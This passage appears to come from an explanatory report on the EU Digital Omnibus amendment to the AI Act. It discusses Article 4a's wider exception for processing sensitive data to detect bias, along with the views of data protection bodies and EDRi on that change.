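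The Omnibus also widened the exception for sensitive data. Article 10(5) had covered only developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a adds deployers of those systems, and developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, under the same six conditions. The official justification is that deployers can also introduce bias, and that systems outside the high-risk list can still do harm, for example by scoring applications for permits. This is a sound argument. An employer's applicants may differ greatly from the people in a developer's test data, and under the old rule only the developer could use the exception.

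In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported the extension but wanted strict limits to prevent abuse, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. CADE Project's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* adds that they wanted to confine it to narrowly defined situations where the risk of harm from bias was demonstrably serious. Legislators partly followed this advice. The final deal restored the test of strict necessity, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, but it only requires that a bias be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

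EDRi opposed the extension more firmly, arguing that it would make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It doubts that pseudonymisation offers enough protection, because AI tools have become good at identifying people from coded records. It also points out that systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the Act's other requirements, so regulators will find it harder to notice if a company misuses the data. This last objection is the most persuasive, since a company could collect data on ethnicity in the name of fairness and few people could check how it then used the data. But if the law banned the collection altogether, the company could keep saying it had no way to know whether its software discriminated.

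The wider exception already applies, but developers of high-risk systems have no duty under Article 10 to look for bias until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4a states that it does not oblige anyone else to test for bias.
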